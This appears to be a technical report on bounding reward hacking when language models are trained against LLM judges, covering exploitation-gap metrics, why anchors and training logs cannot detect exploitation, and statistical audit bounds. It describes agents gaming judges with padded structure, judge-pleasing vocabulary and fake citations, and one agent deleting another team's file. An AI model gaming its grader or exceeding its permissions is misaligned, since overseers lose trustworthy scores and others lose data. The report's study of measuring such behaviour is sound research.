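# From detecting reward drift to guaranteeing limits on reward exploitation

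## What has to be limited, and why an alarm does not limit it

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises its measured score without getting better at the task behind the score. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system produces outputs, something grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the system is a language model answering open questions, training needs far more grades than people can supply, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that the training target then becomes one model's approximation of what people value, and that the model in training can learn to exploit the approximation's blind spots.

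The agent is the model being trained, and its policy is the probability it currently assigns to each possible answer to a prompt. The judge is the model that grades those answers, and its score is the agent's reward. The true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure, such as whether an answer is correct. After each round of grading, training shifts the policy toward answers that scored well, and the judge grades the agent's new answers in the next round.

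Developers who do not fully trust the judge can add two checks. An anchor set is a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels that the judge rescores at intervals. If the scores change, the judge has changed. But because the agent wrote none of the anchors, the agent can find wrong answers that the judge accepts without changing any anchor score. An audit is a trusted label, usually from a person, on an output from the current policy.

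### The gap, the hacked share and the loss

The most direct measure of trouble is the exploitation gap, the policy's mean judge score minus its mean true reward. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\hat{R}$ for the judge's score and $R$ for the true reward, and take averages over the prompts and the policy's answers to them:

$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] - \mathbb{E}[R]$$

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this definition. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their gap has the opposite sign.

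If the judge simply passes or fails each answer, a wrong answer that it passes is called a false pass. A second measure is then the hacked share, the fraction of passed answers that are false passes. A third measure, the loss of true reward, does not use the judge. Developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and the loss is the highest mean true reward of any checkpoint so far minus the current mean true reward.

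A hypothetical training run illustrates the difference between these measures. An agent answers questions that have right and wrong answers. The judge never rejects a correct answer, so all its errors are false passes, and the gap equals the percentage of all answers that are false passes. The reference policy is the policy before any training against the judge.

| Invented run | Judge passes | Correct | False passes (the gap) | Hacked share | Loss since best checkpoint |
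|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 65% | 5% | 5/70, about 7% | 0 |
| Checkpoint A | 90% | 78% | 12% | 12/90, about 13% | 0 |
| Checkpoint B | 96% | 60% | 36% | 36/96, about 38% | 18 points |

By checkpoint A, the gap has more than doubled and the hacked share has nearly doubled, yet the agent answers 13 more questions per hundred correctly. It learned some exploitation but more skill. Between A and B, the judge's score rises another 6 points, so the run still seems to be going well to anyone watching only that score, but the share of correct answers falls below its level at the start of training. Wang and colleagues cite an older definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing the proxy lowers the expected true reward. Checkpoint A is not hacked under that definition, although 12% of its answers are false passes.

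In the invented run, the gap is the pass rate multiplied by the hacked share, so the gap can also be small when the hacked share is large, if the pass rate is low. Suppose that on harder questions the judge passed only 40% of answers, and a quarter of those were wrong. The gap would be 10 points, smaller than at A, but the hacked share would be 25%, nearly twice A's. Real data show a similar pattern. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, against 26.1% for tasks passed without cheating. The difference is only 15.4 points, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Checkpoint B has almost the same hacked share, with a gap more than twice as large.

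Because the gap is a difference of averages, it can mislead in two ways. First, a judge that also rejects correct answers can have a gap of zero while passing many wrong ones, because the two kinds of error cancel. Second, as Wahi points out, a judge that adds the same constant to every score has a gap but does no harm, since it still ranks the answers correctly. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the reference policy (7 points at A and 31 at B), but holds that neither the gap nor its growth replaces reporting the judge score and the true reward separately. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

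Which quantity to limit depends on the decision. Someone who will use only the answers that the judge accepts needs a limit on the hacked share. A developer choosing which checkpoint to keep cares most about the loss, but limiting it requires knowing the true reward at both the best checkpoint and the present one. Limiting the gap requires audits at only one checkpoint, and it also gives a minimum for the true reward, which is the judge score minus the gap. Judge scores are easy to collect in large numbers, so a developer can know the 90% pass rate at A almost exactly. A proof that the gap at A is at most 15 points would then show that at least 75% of the answers are correct. Any limit below 25 points would show that A beats the reference policy's 65%.

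### A real run with the same shape

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to answer medical questions. A judge model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted fraction of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, the judge and a stronger model from another company both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 health questions from outside the training data. The stronger model cost 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for these periodic checks and not for the reward.

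At first both scores rose. Near step 240 the independent score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. By step 600 the independent score was below its earlier peak. Late in training the agent's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied the criteria about structure but added little content.

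A second run, on science questions, shows that the size of the gap is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the medical run had a gap of 40.3 points and an independent score 3 points below its peak. The science run had a smaller gap, 37.2 points, but its independent score was 17 points below its peak.

The judge's errors in these runs were almost all in one direction, as in the invented run. At step 600 of the medical run, when criteria are counted individually, the training judge accepted 41.5% that the stronger model rejected and rejected only 2.5% that the stronger model accepted.

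Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap, because their independent grader is another language model with errors of its own. They base their argument on the two curves diverging. A constant bias in the grader would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the other rose. Errors that change with the agent's style could, and they concede that the divergence does not rule this out. They also did only one training run for nearly every setting. The curves are good evidence that these agents learned to exploit their judge, but they do not establish an upper limit on that exploitation.

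### Alarms and guarantees

An alarm tests for change. Its designer fixes the probability of a false alarm, which is the chance that it sounds when nothing has changed. A guarantee states that the gap is at most some number, and its designer fixes the probability that this statement is false. The invented run shows why a quiet alarm is not even a weak guarantee.

Suppose the developers audit 20 randomly chosen outputs of the current policy and sound the alarm if four or more are false passes. Under the reference policy, 5% of outputs are false passes and the alarm sounds only 1.6% of the time, so false alarms are rare. At checkpoint A the rate is 12%, and the alarm does not sound 79% of the time, even though the gap has more than doubled. Even at checkpoint B, it fails to sound about one time in 27. The design fixes only how often the alarm sounds under the reference policy, so it does not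 limit how often the alarm misses a real increase in false passes.

Suppose the 20 labels in the audit at A include three false passes, so the alarm does not sound. If the true rate of false passes were 34.4%, an audit of 20 would find three or fewer just 5% of the time, and at any higher rate even less often. The developers can therefore state that the gap is at most 34.4 points, using a method that is wrong at most 5% of the time. This guarantee is valid but weak, because subtracting 34.4 points from the 90% pass rate leaves a floor of about 56% correct answers, which is too low to show that the agent has improved on the reference policy.

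That calculation depends on three ideas from sampling. The first is random sampling, which gives every output in question the same chance of being audited. If the auditors choose answers that look suspicious or are quick to check, the calculation no longer applies. The second is the confidence level, here 95%. Over many fresh audits, at least 95% of the limits computed this way would be at or above the true gap, but the auditors cannot tell from a single audit whether its limit is one of them. The third is that the limit is one-sided, which means it gives a maximum for the gap but no minimum. Developers lose nothing if the gap is smaller than they feared, so they can assign the whole 5% of permitted error to the chance that the limit is below the true gap.

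More labels also improve an alarm, but they do not turn it into a guarantee. With 2,000 audits, the developers could set an alarm that would sound at checkpoint A practically every time, even though A is the best policy the run ever produces. The alarm would correctly detect a change, but deciding whether to stop training requires a number for how bad things could be.

Such a number means little by itself. A certificate is a bound stated together with everything it depends on:

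- the quantity, since a limit on the gap is not a limit on the hacked share or the loss;
- the policy, down to the exact checkpoint and the settings for drawing answers from it, since a bound for A carries no information about B;
- the prompts, and how the developers chose them;
- the confidence level, and whether it covers a single planned look at the data or repeated looks during training;
- the assumptions, such as that the auditors sampled at random and labelled correctly, and that nobody changed the judge in the meantime.

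The 20 audits would give an upper bound of 34.4 points on checkpoint A's exploitation gap for questions drawn at random from the training set. The method errs at most 5% of the time when used once, provided that the human labels are right and the judge has stayed the same.

### Cheating rates of current models

Published figures on cheating seldom come in that form, and they measure something different. In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's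 Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes more than false passes. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

The spread shows that exploitation remains common in some current models and is rare in others. The sampling error is considerable, though. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the upper end is nearly double the headline rate. Even a precise rate would describe only a finished model on a fixed set of tasks. It would not limit what the model does after further training against a different judge, because that training would produce a new policy and reward it for exploiting the new judge's errors.

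## Which labels a limit needs

Before any audit, developers who train an agent against a judge already have the judge's scores on the anchors and a training record of every prompt, answer, score and update. Without further assumptions, neither supports a useful limit on the exploitation gap.

### What frozen anchors can show

Suppose the anchor set in the invented run has 200 answers by the reference policy, ten of them false passes. The judge never rejects a correct answer, so it agrees with the human labels on the other 190, or 95%. The developers rescore the anchors at checkpoint A and at checkpoint B, where 36% of the agent's answers are false passes. They find 95% agreement both times, since training changes neither the judge nor the anchors.

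Li (2026) uses this insensitivity in *Who Drifted*, which considers a company that monitors a language-model product with a judge run by another provider. When scores fall, the company cannot tell whether the product got worse or the provider changed the judge. Li's method regularly rescores a randomly drawn anchor of human-labelled items and tracks the judge's score minus the human label. Because the items and their labels are fixed, Li proves that only a change in the judge can shift the distribution of this difference. The same proof applies in training, where the agent takes the place of the product.

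Even a change of judge can go unnoticed if there are too few anchors. Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried to detect the replacement with a test designed for continuous monitoring. The test detected it in 4 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 monitored items, and in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one rescoring per five items. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the same two changes raised detection from 4 runs to 50.

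Anchors can also support a guarantee about the judge. Suppose the developers rescore all 200 anchors in the invented run and every pass or fail matches the original verdict. If the judge now gave a different verdict on more than 1.5% of such answers, 200 matches would occur less than 5% of the time. The developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of verdicts on such answers have changed. Because the anchors are random answers from the reference policy, this guarantee does not cover the kinds of answer that the agent has learned to write since.

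The human labels must also stay valid. Li points out that if people's standard of quality changes, someone must refresh the anchor set before a disagreement between the judge and the anchors can again indicate that the judge has changed. Refreshing the set with random answers from the current policy would amount to auditing that policy.

### Two worlds with the same training record

The training record seems more promising, because it does contain the agent's current answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that it cannot support a general guarantee either. They study training against a fixed automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer and never rejects a correct one. The checker has the role of the judge in the invented run. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the judge's score $\hat{R}(x,y)$ and the true reward $R(x,y)$ are each either 1 or 0.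 All that the developers know about correctness is then

$$R(x,y) \le \hat{R}(x,y) \quad \text{for every prompt and answer.}$$

A labelling of answers as right or wrong is compatible with the judge if it satisfies this inequality. Every compatible labelling marks all rejected answers wrong, but it can mark each accepted answer either right or wrong.

The same training procedure, run with the same random numbers, produces identical records in an honest world, where every accepted answer is correct, and a hacked world, where some are false passes. Both runs start from the same policy, so they draw the same prompt and produce the same answer. The judge gives the same verdict, and the training algorithm makes the same update. Because the true reward never enters the calculation, the two policies also match at every later step.

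The record therefore has the same probability distribution in both worlds (Moya and colleagues' Proposition 4.1). Any monitor that uses only the record raises its alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of honest runs, it detects 5% of hacked ones. More training data and extra queries to the judge do not help, because the results would be the same in both worlds. In the invented run, the developers would have recorded the same pass rates of 70%, 90% and 96% if every accepted answer had been correct.

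The argument about alarms also applies to limits. One labelling compatible with the record makes every accepted answer wrong. In that world, the gap equals the pass rate, so a method with 95% confidence must give a limit at least that high in 95% of runs. The record has the same distribution in every compatible world, so the method gives equally high limits in the honest one. At checkpoint A, the record alone supports a limit of 90 points on the gap, so the lower limit on correct answers is zero.

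Training can come close to that extreme. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open-weight language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, a gap almost as large as the acceptance rate allowed. The researchers designed the task to encourage such answers, and the model had already learned some wrong answers that the checker would accept from its initial demonstrations.

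Adding the anchors to the record does not remove the problem. Two labellings can agree on every anchor and still differ on the answers the agent now writes. Training and rescoring would then produce the same combined record under either labelling.

### Finding false passes, or reducing them blindly

Even if the developers learn that the agent produces false passes, they cannot tell which accepted answers are false passes. To prove this, Moya and colleagues take a hacked world and reverse the label of every accepted answer, so that correct answers become false passes and vice versa. At checkpoint B, this changes 60% correct answers and 36% false passes to 36% correct answers and 60% false passes. Both worlds contain false passes and produce the same record. Any classification of an accepted answer is right in exactly one of the two worlds. A monitor's error probabilities in the two worlds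 therefore sum to 1, so in at least one of them its error probability is at least one half (Proposition 4.2).

If developers do not identify false passes, no training correction based only on the record can guarantee, in both the original and reversed worlds, that false passes become less likely while correct answers stay at least as likely (Proposition 4.3). An update that achieves this in the original world makes correct answers less likely in the reversed one. This applies to a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but does not determine whether it moves toward correct answers or toward false passes. Developers could still reduce false passes by making all accepted answers rarer, but this would make correct answers rarer too.

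These results hold even if the judge might reject some correct answers. Allowing for this only adds to the labellings compatible with its verdicts, so the ones used in the proofs remain compatible.

### Reversed outcomes

A learner with more freedom than a monitor faces the same obstacle. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) considers a learner that can try any policy for any number of episodes. It can also pay to uncover hidden facts while it acts, and pay separately for a trusted label on the outcome. Wang calls uncovering hidden facts an "audit" and the outcome label a "verification". An audit in this report corresponds to Wang's verification.

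A robot must judge whether a door is safe to open, and it can choose to read two hidden sensors. In one world the door is safe when the sensors agree, and in the other it is safe when they disagree. A robot that never requests an outcome label observes the same things in both worlds, so it ends up with the same policy in both. Every decision that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the policy's success rates in the two worlds add up to at most 1.

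Let $V^*$ be the success rate of the best possible policy, which Wang assumes is the same in both worlds. A policy's regret is $V^*$ minus its own success rate. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to at least $2V^* - 1$, so at least one of them is $V^* - \tfrac{1}{2}$ or more. Wang concludes in Proposition 3 that a learner without outcome labels has at least a 50% chance of ending with regret that large in at least one of the worlds. If the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, that regret is at least 40 percentage points. No certificate with an error probability below one half can guarantee regret below $V^* - \tfrac{1}{2}$ in both worlds.

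This result applies to the reversed labellings of Moya and colleagues whenever each question has both a correct answer and a wrong one that the judge accepts. A perfect policy then exists in both worlds, so $V^* = 1$. In one of them, an agent that learns only from the judge has at least a 50% chance of learning a policy that answers at most half the questions correctly. Wang also notes that the sensor readings would be enough, without outcome labels, if the robot knew in advance that agreement means safety.

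### What a limited number of audits can achieve

Once the learner can obtain some labels, the next question is how many it needs. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) proves a lower bound on regret for a learner that repeatedly chooses among fixed configurations of an AI system, such as different prompts. After each choice, the learner sees a readily available diagnostic, such as the category of the request, and decides whether to obtain a trusted pass-or-fail label. It can obtain at most $M$ labels in $T$ rounds. Regret is the total true quality lost compared with always using the best configuration.

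The bound assumes that the diagnostic categories occur with known frequencies that do not depend on the configuration. It also assumes that labels help to compare configurations only in some categories, and that the learner is not told which ones. In those categories, a configuration is assumed to move the success rate at most 25 percentage points away from 50%.

In a simpler case, where every label is informative, two configurations succeed with probabilities $\tfrac{1}{2}+x$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}-x$, and the learner does not know which is better. Wu proves that for one of the two possible arrangements,

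$$\text{expected regret} \ge \frac{xT}{2}\,e^{-\kappa M}, \qquad \kappa = 2x\log\frac{1+2x}{1-2x}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much one label helps to distinguish the arrangements. If the success rates are 55% and 45%, $\kappa$ is about 0.02. The average loss per round is then at least 1.7 percentage points with 20 audits and at least 0.34 points with 100. Choosing at random would lose 5 points. Over a million rounds, a learner with 20 audits would average at least 16,700 more failures than the best configuration. Smaller differences take far more audits to detect. If the success rates are 51% and 49%, reducing the exponential factor by the same amount takes about 25 times as many.

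A learner needs more audits when it doesn't know which categories have informative labels. Wu's general bound includes a number $\tau^*$ that grows as the learner has to spread its audits over more categories to be sure of reaching an informative one. Suppose a system has $d$ settings, only one of which matters, and let $\Delta$ be that setting's effect on success in the informative categories. Until the learner has made more than $3d\tau^*/(64\Delta^2)$ audits, its worst-case regret is at least half that of choosing blindly. With ten settings, $\tau^* = 10$ and an effect of 10 percentage points, this holds for up to 468 audits. If the informative categories follow no pattern, the required number of audits grows with the square of $\tau^*$.

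Wu's bound is on regret, not the exploitation gap, and it applies to a fixed menu of configurations, whereas training keeps producing new policies. It does not give the number of audits a certificate requires. But it shows that a few labels do not remove the problem, even if the learner chooses well when to request them.

### Two ways to get a limit

The most direct solution is to label random outputs of the current policy. Each label rules out only the labellings that disagree with it on that one answer, so a limit on the other answers still relies on random sampling. In the invented run, 20 random audits would miss every false pass about once in 7,500 attempts at checkpoint B, and about once in 13 at checkpoint A, where false passes are rarer. Labelling takes human labour, and the developers must repeat it for a later checkpoint if they want a limit on that one.

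Random selection can give some outputs a higher chance of being labeled than others. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a model update has made things worse, using a judge's scores to help decide which outputs to label. The selection rule can use only information available before the label, and it must give every eligible output some minimum chance of selection. Under these conditions, the bound remains valid even if the judge is stale, biased or adversarial, although such a judge can waste labels.

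Trying to predict where labels will be most useful is risky. In Wu's simulations, using an accurate model of which labels were informative reduced regret. But when Wu estimated the model from 144 labels on JudgeBench, a set of tasks for testing judges, regret was 12 to 16 times that of uniform auditing.

There is also evidence for labelling what the system currently produces. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment on training a verifier of computer programs, in which 150 labels on programs the current verifier selected improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. The verifier's mistakes mattered most on the selected programs. This result concerns improving a verifier, and labels chosen this way would not by themselves give a bound.

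Instead of collecting new labels, developers could make an assumption about how the judge's errors change as the policy moves. They could audit the reference policy once and then argue that a policy close to it cannot be much worse. This requires fewer labels, but the limit weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, unless they assume more. If they assumed that the hacked share stays at its original 5/70, they would estimate a gap of about 7 points at checkpoint B, where the true gap is 36, and they could not detect the mistake from the training record.

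### Monitors that know the task

The impossibility results are about the worst case. Moya and colleagues stress that the results do not imply that every monitor fails on every task. The proofs require both worlds to remain possible, and knowledge of the task can rule one out. If a judge accepts "5" as the sum of 2 and 2, a labelling that marks the answer correct is consistent with the judge's verdict, but anyone who knows arithmetic can rule that labelling out.

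*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) gives an example where such knowledge is necessary. An agent works on fictional orders and delivery records, and its score is the fraction of the orders it submits that are marked complete. It can inflate the score by leaving out required orders or by marking orders complete without support. Three scripted episodes have the same score and the same true progress, so the gap between score and progress is also the same. To tell exploitation from ordinary failure, the researchers replay the agent's actions in a simulator, undo one suspected trick and compute the score again. If the score falls, the trick had inflated it. This works because the simulator contains the task's rules and the list of required orders, which can't be recovered from the score alone. The test cannot show whether the agent took the shortcut deliberately or was confused.

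A monitor without that information can do very badly. In one test, *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the agent's visible actions and the final result, but no records of how the grading system determined the reward. The model flagged 35% of the runs that involved reward hacking and 62.5% of those that did not. This result illustrates the theoretical limit but doesn't prove it, because the test used one model on a small sample and the visible actions contain some information about correctness.

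A well-informed monitor may therefore be a much better alarm than the worst case suggests. But a certificate based on its verdicts also needs a limit on how often the monitor misses false passes by the current policy. Developers need audits to establish that limit unless the task's rules provide it, as a complete simulator's rules might.

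## Bounding exploitation at one frozen checkpoint

The simplest way to obtain a valid limit is to freeze one checkpoint and audit a random sample of its answers. The developers first record the checkpoint, the settings for drawing answers, the population of prompts, the number of audits and the confidence level. They then draw prompts at random from that population, have the frozen policy answer each prompt once, and give the answers to human auditors. The auditors do not see the judge's scores, because knowing that an answer passed may make them more likely to accept it. The developers then count the false passes and compute an upper bound. Judge scores on unaudited answers could tighten the bound, but this procedure does not use them. It also assumes that the auditors' labels are correct.

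In the invented run, 400 audits at checkpoint A find 48 false passes, or 12%. Another 400 audits might have found 40 or 56, so the bound has to allow for sampling error.

An audit can bound exploitation at a frozen checkpoint only if the audited answers are chosen at random. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares two ways of allocating a fixed share of audits during training. Early in training, audits aimed at the answers most likely to reinforce hacking caught a hack 55% to 63% of the time, against 44% to 46% for audits in random order. The targeted audits were better for correcting the agent, but a hacking rate read directly from them would have been too high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes hand-labelling a convenience sample as common practice, but requires a random sample.

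### Computing the bound

Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the $i$th audited answer is a false pass and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{p}$ be the average of the $n$ values. Because the judge in the invented run never rejects a correct answer, the expected value of each $Z_i$ is the gap $g$. Hoeffding's inequality, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves in full, gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

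$$g \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof limits the probability that the sample average falls short of $g$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. It uses Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. For any $\lambda > 0$, this gives

$$\Pr(g - \hat{p} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda (g - Z_i)}\Big].$$

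If the audits are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Each mean is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any quantity between 0 and 1. Choosing $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ leaves $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the formula. With 400 audits and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.1 points, so the gap at A is at most 18.1 points.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound uses the fact that each label has only two possible outcomes, while Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values. The exact bound is the highest rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur at least 5% of the time. If the true rate were 15.0%, 48 or fewer false passes would turn up in 400 audits about 5% of the time, so the bound at A is 15.0 points. The 34.4-point limit from 20 audits came from the same calculation. A 15-point limit is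 low enough to show that A beats the reference policy.

The exact bound does not apply to graded scores, such as the fraction of a rubric that an answer satisfies. Seldin gives a bound that does, and that is never looser than Hoeffding's. It is the largest $p$ for which

$$\hat{p}\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{p} + (1-\hat{p})\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-p} \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the binary KL divergence, which measures how far the observed rate is from a candidate rate. At A, this gives 16.3 points.

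When graded scores vary little, the empirical Bernstein bound can do much better. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from the observation that Hoeffding's margin is the same however much the values vary. An older inequality uses the true variance, which nobody can observe. They replace it with the sample variance $V_n$, at the price of a larger last term:

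$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Suppose the judge and the auditors both score answers from 0 to 1. The difference between their scores on one answer can range from −1 to 1, which doubles Hoeffding's margin to 12.2 points with 400 audits. If the differences have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the empirical Bernstein margin is 5.7 points. With 2,000 audits, the margins fall to 5.5 points for Hoeffding and 1.5 points for empirical Bernstein.

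For pass-or-fail labels, the exact bound is the one to use:

| Invented audit | Exact binomial | KL | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 false passes in 400 | 15.0% | 16.3% | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| 240 false passes in 2,000 | 13.3% | 13.9% | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| No false passes in 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

At a rate of 12%, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter than Hoeffding's only after about 640 labels, because the last term in the Bernstein bound shrinks slowly. The developers should choose the method before they see the labels, since picking the smallest of several bounds can raise the chance of error above 5%.

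Many evaluations use a normal approximation, adding a multiple of the estimated standard error to the average. For 48 in 400 this gives 14.7%, close to the exact figure. For the 20 audits with three false passes it gives 28.1% instead of 34.4%, and for a sample with no failures it gives zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals below a few hundred data points. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed labels at random, also gives zero for a sample with no failures, because none of the resamples can contain one. In simulations, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly all settings, and advises against them below 100 items.

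The same 400 audits can also give an upper limit on the hacked share. If the judge passed 360 of the audited answers, those 360 are a random sample of passed answers, and 48 of them, or 13.3%, are false passes. The exact bound on the hacked share is 16.6%. To claim both limits at once with 95% confidence, the developers would have to compute each at 97.5%.

### When the audit finds nothing

If none of $n$ audited answers is a false pass, the exact bound has a simple form. At a true rate $p$, a clean sample has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the bound, and solving for $n$ gives the number of clean audits that would show a rate below $\varepsilon$:

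$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n}, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Bounding the rate below 1% with 95% confidence requires $n = 299$ clean audits. At this confidence level, the bound is roughly $3/n$. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 for the same conclusion.

The formula gives the number of labels needed if the audits find no false passes. A policy whose true rate is 0.5% satisfies the 1% limit, but 299 audits of it will find no false passes only 22% of the time. With 473 audits, the developers could tolerate one false pass and still show a rate below 1%. They have to choose between the two plans in advance, because carrying on to 473 after finding a false pass in the first 299 would give them two chances to succeed. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that an interval of this kind has its stated coverage only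 if the number of queries is fixed beforehand.

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) audit a real reward for agents that search documents and cite what they find. They altered logged answers to cheat in known ways and checked whether each altered version scored at least as well as the original. Neither deleting the searches nor citing a nonexistent document worked on any of 593 questions. They report an upper bound of 0.50% on the success rate and stress that this does not mean zero risk. The bound applies only to those two tricks. On the same questions, citing a real document that the agent had never retrieved worked 13.7% of the time when they chose the highest-scoring of 16 such documents.

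### Rare severe failures

A limit on the average gap does little to limit rare but very harmful failures. Suppose one answer in 1,000 at checkpoint A is a false pass that would make a user delete important files. An audit of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing no such answer. If it does contain one, that answer counts the same as one with a wrong date, and the bound barely changes.

Giving severe failures more weight does not solve this. If an ordinary false pass counts as 1 and a severe one as 100, the average loss at A is about 0.22. But the losses now range from 0 to 100, so Hoeffding's margin grows to 6.1, almost 30 times the average. The empirical Bernstein bound does not help either. A sample without severe failures would have a low variance, but the bound's last term also grows with the range.

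The developers should bound severe failure separately, as a yes-or-no event. If none of the 400 audited answers is a severe failure, the rate is at most 0.75% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a product that gives a million answers a day could still have 7,500 severe failures among them. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 audits with no severe failures, so random auditing alone is seldom a practical way to rule out rare severe failures.

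### Growth since the reference policy

The judge made some errors before training began, so developers may want to limit how much the gap has grown. This takes an audit of each policy. The growth is largest when the gap at A is as high, and the reference gap as low, as the data allow. The developers therefore subtract a lower bound for the reference policy from an upper bound for A:

$$g_A - g_{\text{ref}} \le U_A - L_{\text{ref}}$$

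This fails only if at least one of the two bounds fails. If each has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance that either fails is at most the sum, 5%. This limit holds even if the samples are related, so the developers can give both policies the same prompts.

Suppose an audit of 400 reference answers finds 20 false passes. At 97.5% confidence, the upper bound at A is 15.6% and the lower bound for the reference policy is 3.1%, so the gap has grown by at most 12.5 points, compared with an estimate of 7 points. The margin between the estimate and the bound is wider than for A alone because both samples contribute uncertainty and each bound uses a higher confidence level. Using the lower bound at A and the upper bound for the reference policy instead shows, with 95% confidence, that the gap has grown by at least 1.4 points.

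### What counts as one observation

Hoeffding's proof and the exact bound both require independent labels. Suppose the developers obtain their 400 answers by drawing 40 prompts and sampling ten answers to each. A policy late in training may give nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, and then the ten labels contain little more information than one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about several questions on one passage of text, which count as a single observation if their scores always agree.

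Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. With ten answers per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so 400 labels give about as much information as 73 independent ones.

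Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when a sample of 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the grouping stayed about as wide, so nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Grouping matters less when items within a group are less alike. For software tasks from the same repository, Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for the templates.

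An estimated $\rho$ is useful for planning, but a guarantee should not depend on it. The safe method is for developers to sample whole episodes at random, average the labels within each one, and use the number of episodes as the sample size. An episode contains all the related outputs, such as a prompt with all its answers or a conversation with all its turns. Liu and colleagues treat repeated questions this way, counting each question once. For 40 prompts with ten answers each, an overall average of 12% then gives a KL bound of 28%. Wrongly treating the 400 labels as independent would give 15%. Drawing 400 prompts and labelling one answer to each uses the same number of labels and makes the 15% bound valid.

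For conversations, the developers must also choose which rate to limit. If 12% of turns in ten-turn conversations are false passes, the share of conversations with at least one could be anywhere from 12% to 100%, depending on how the false passes cluster. A user who relies on every turn needs a limit on that share. Each conversation either contains a false pass or doesn't, so the exact bound applies here too.

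### What the result covers

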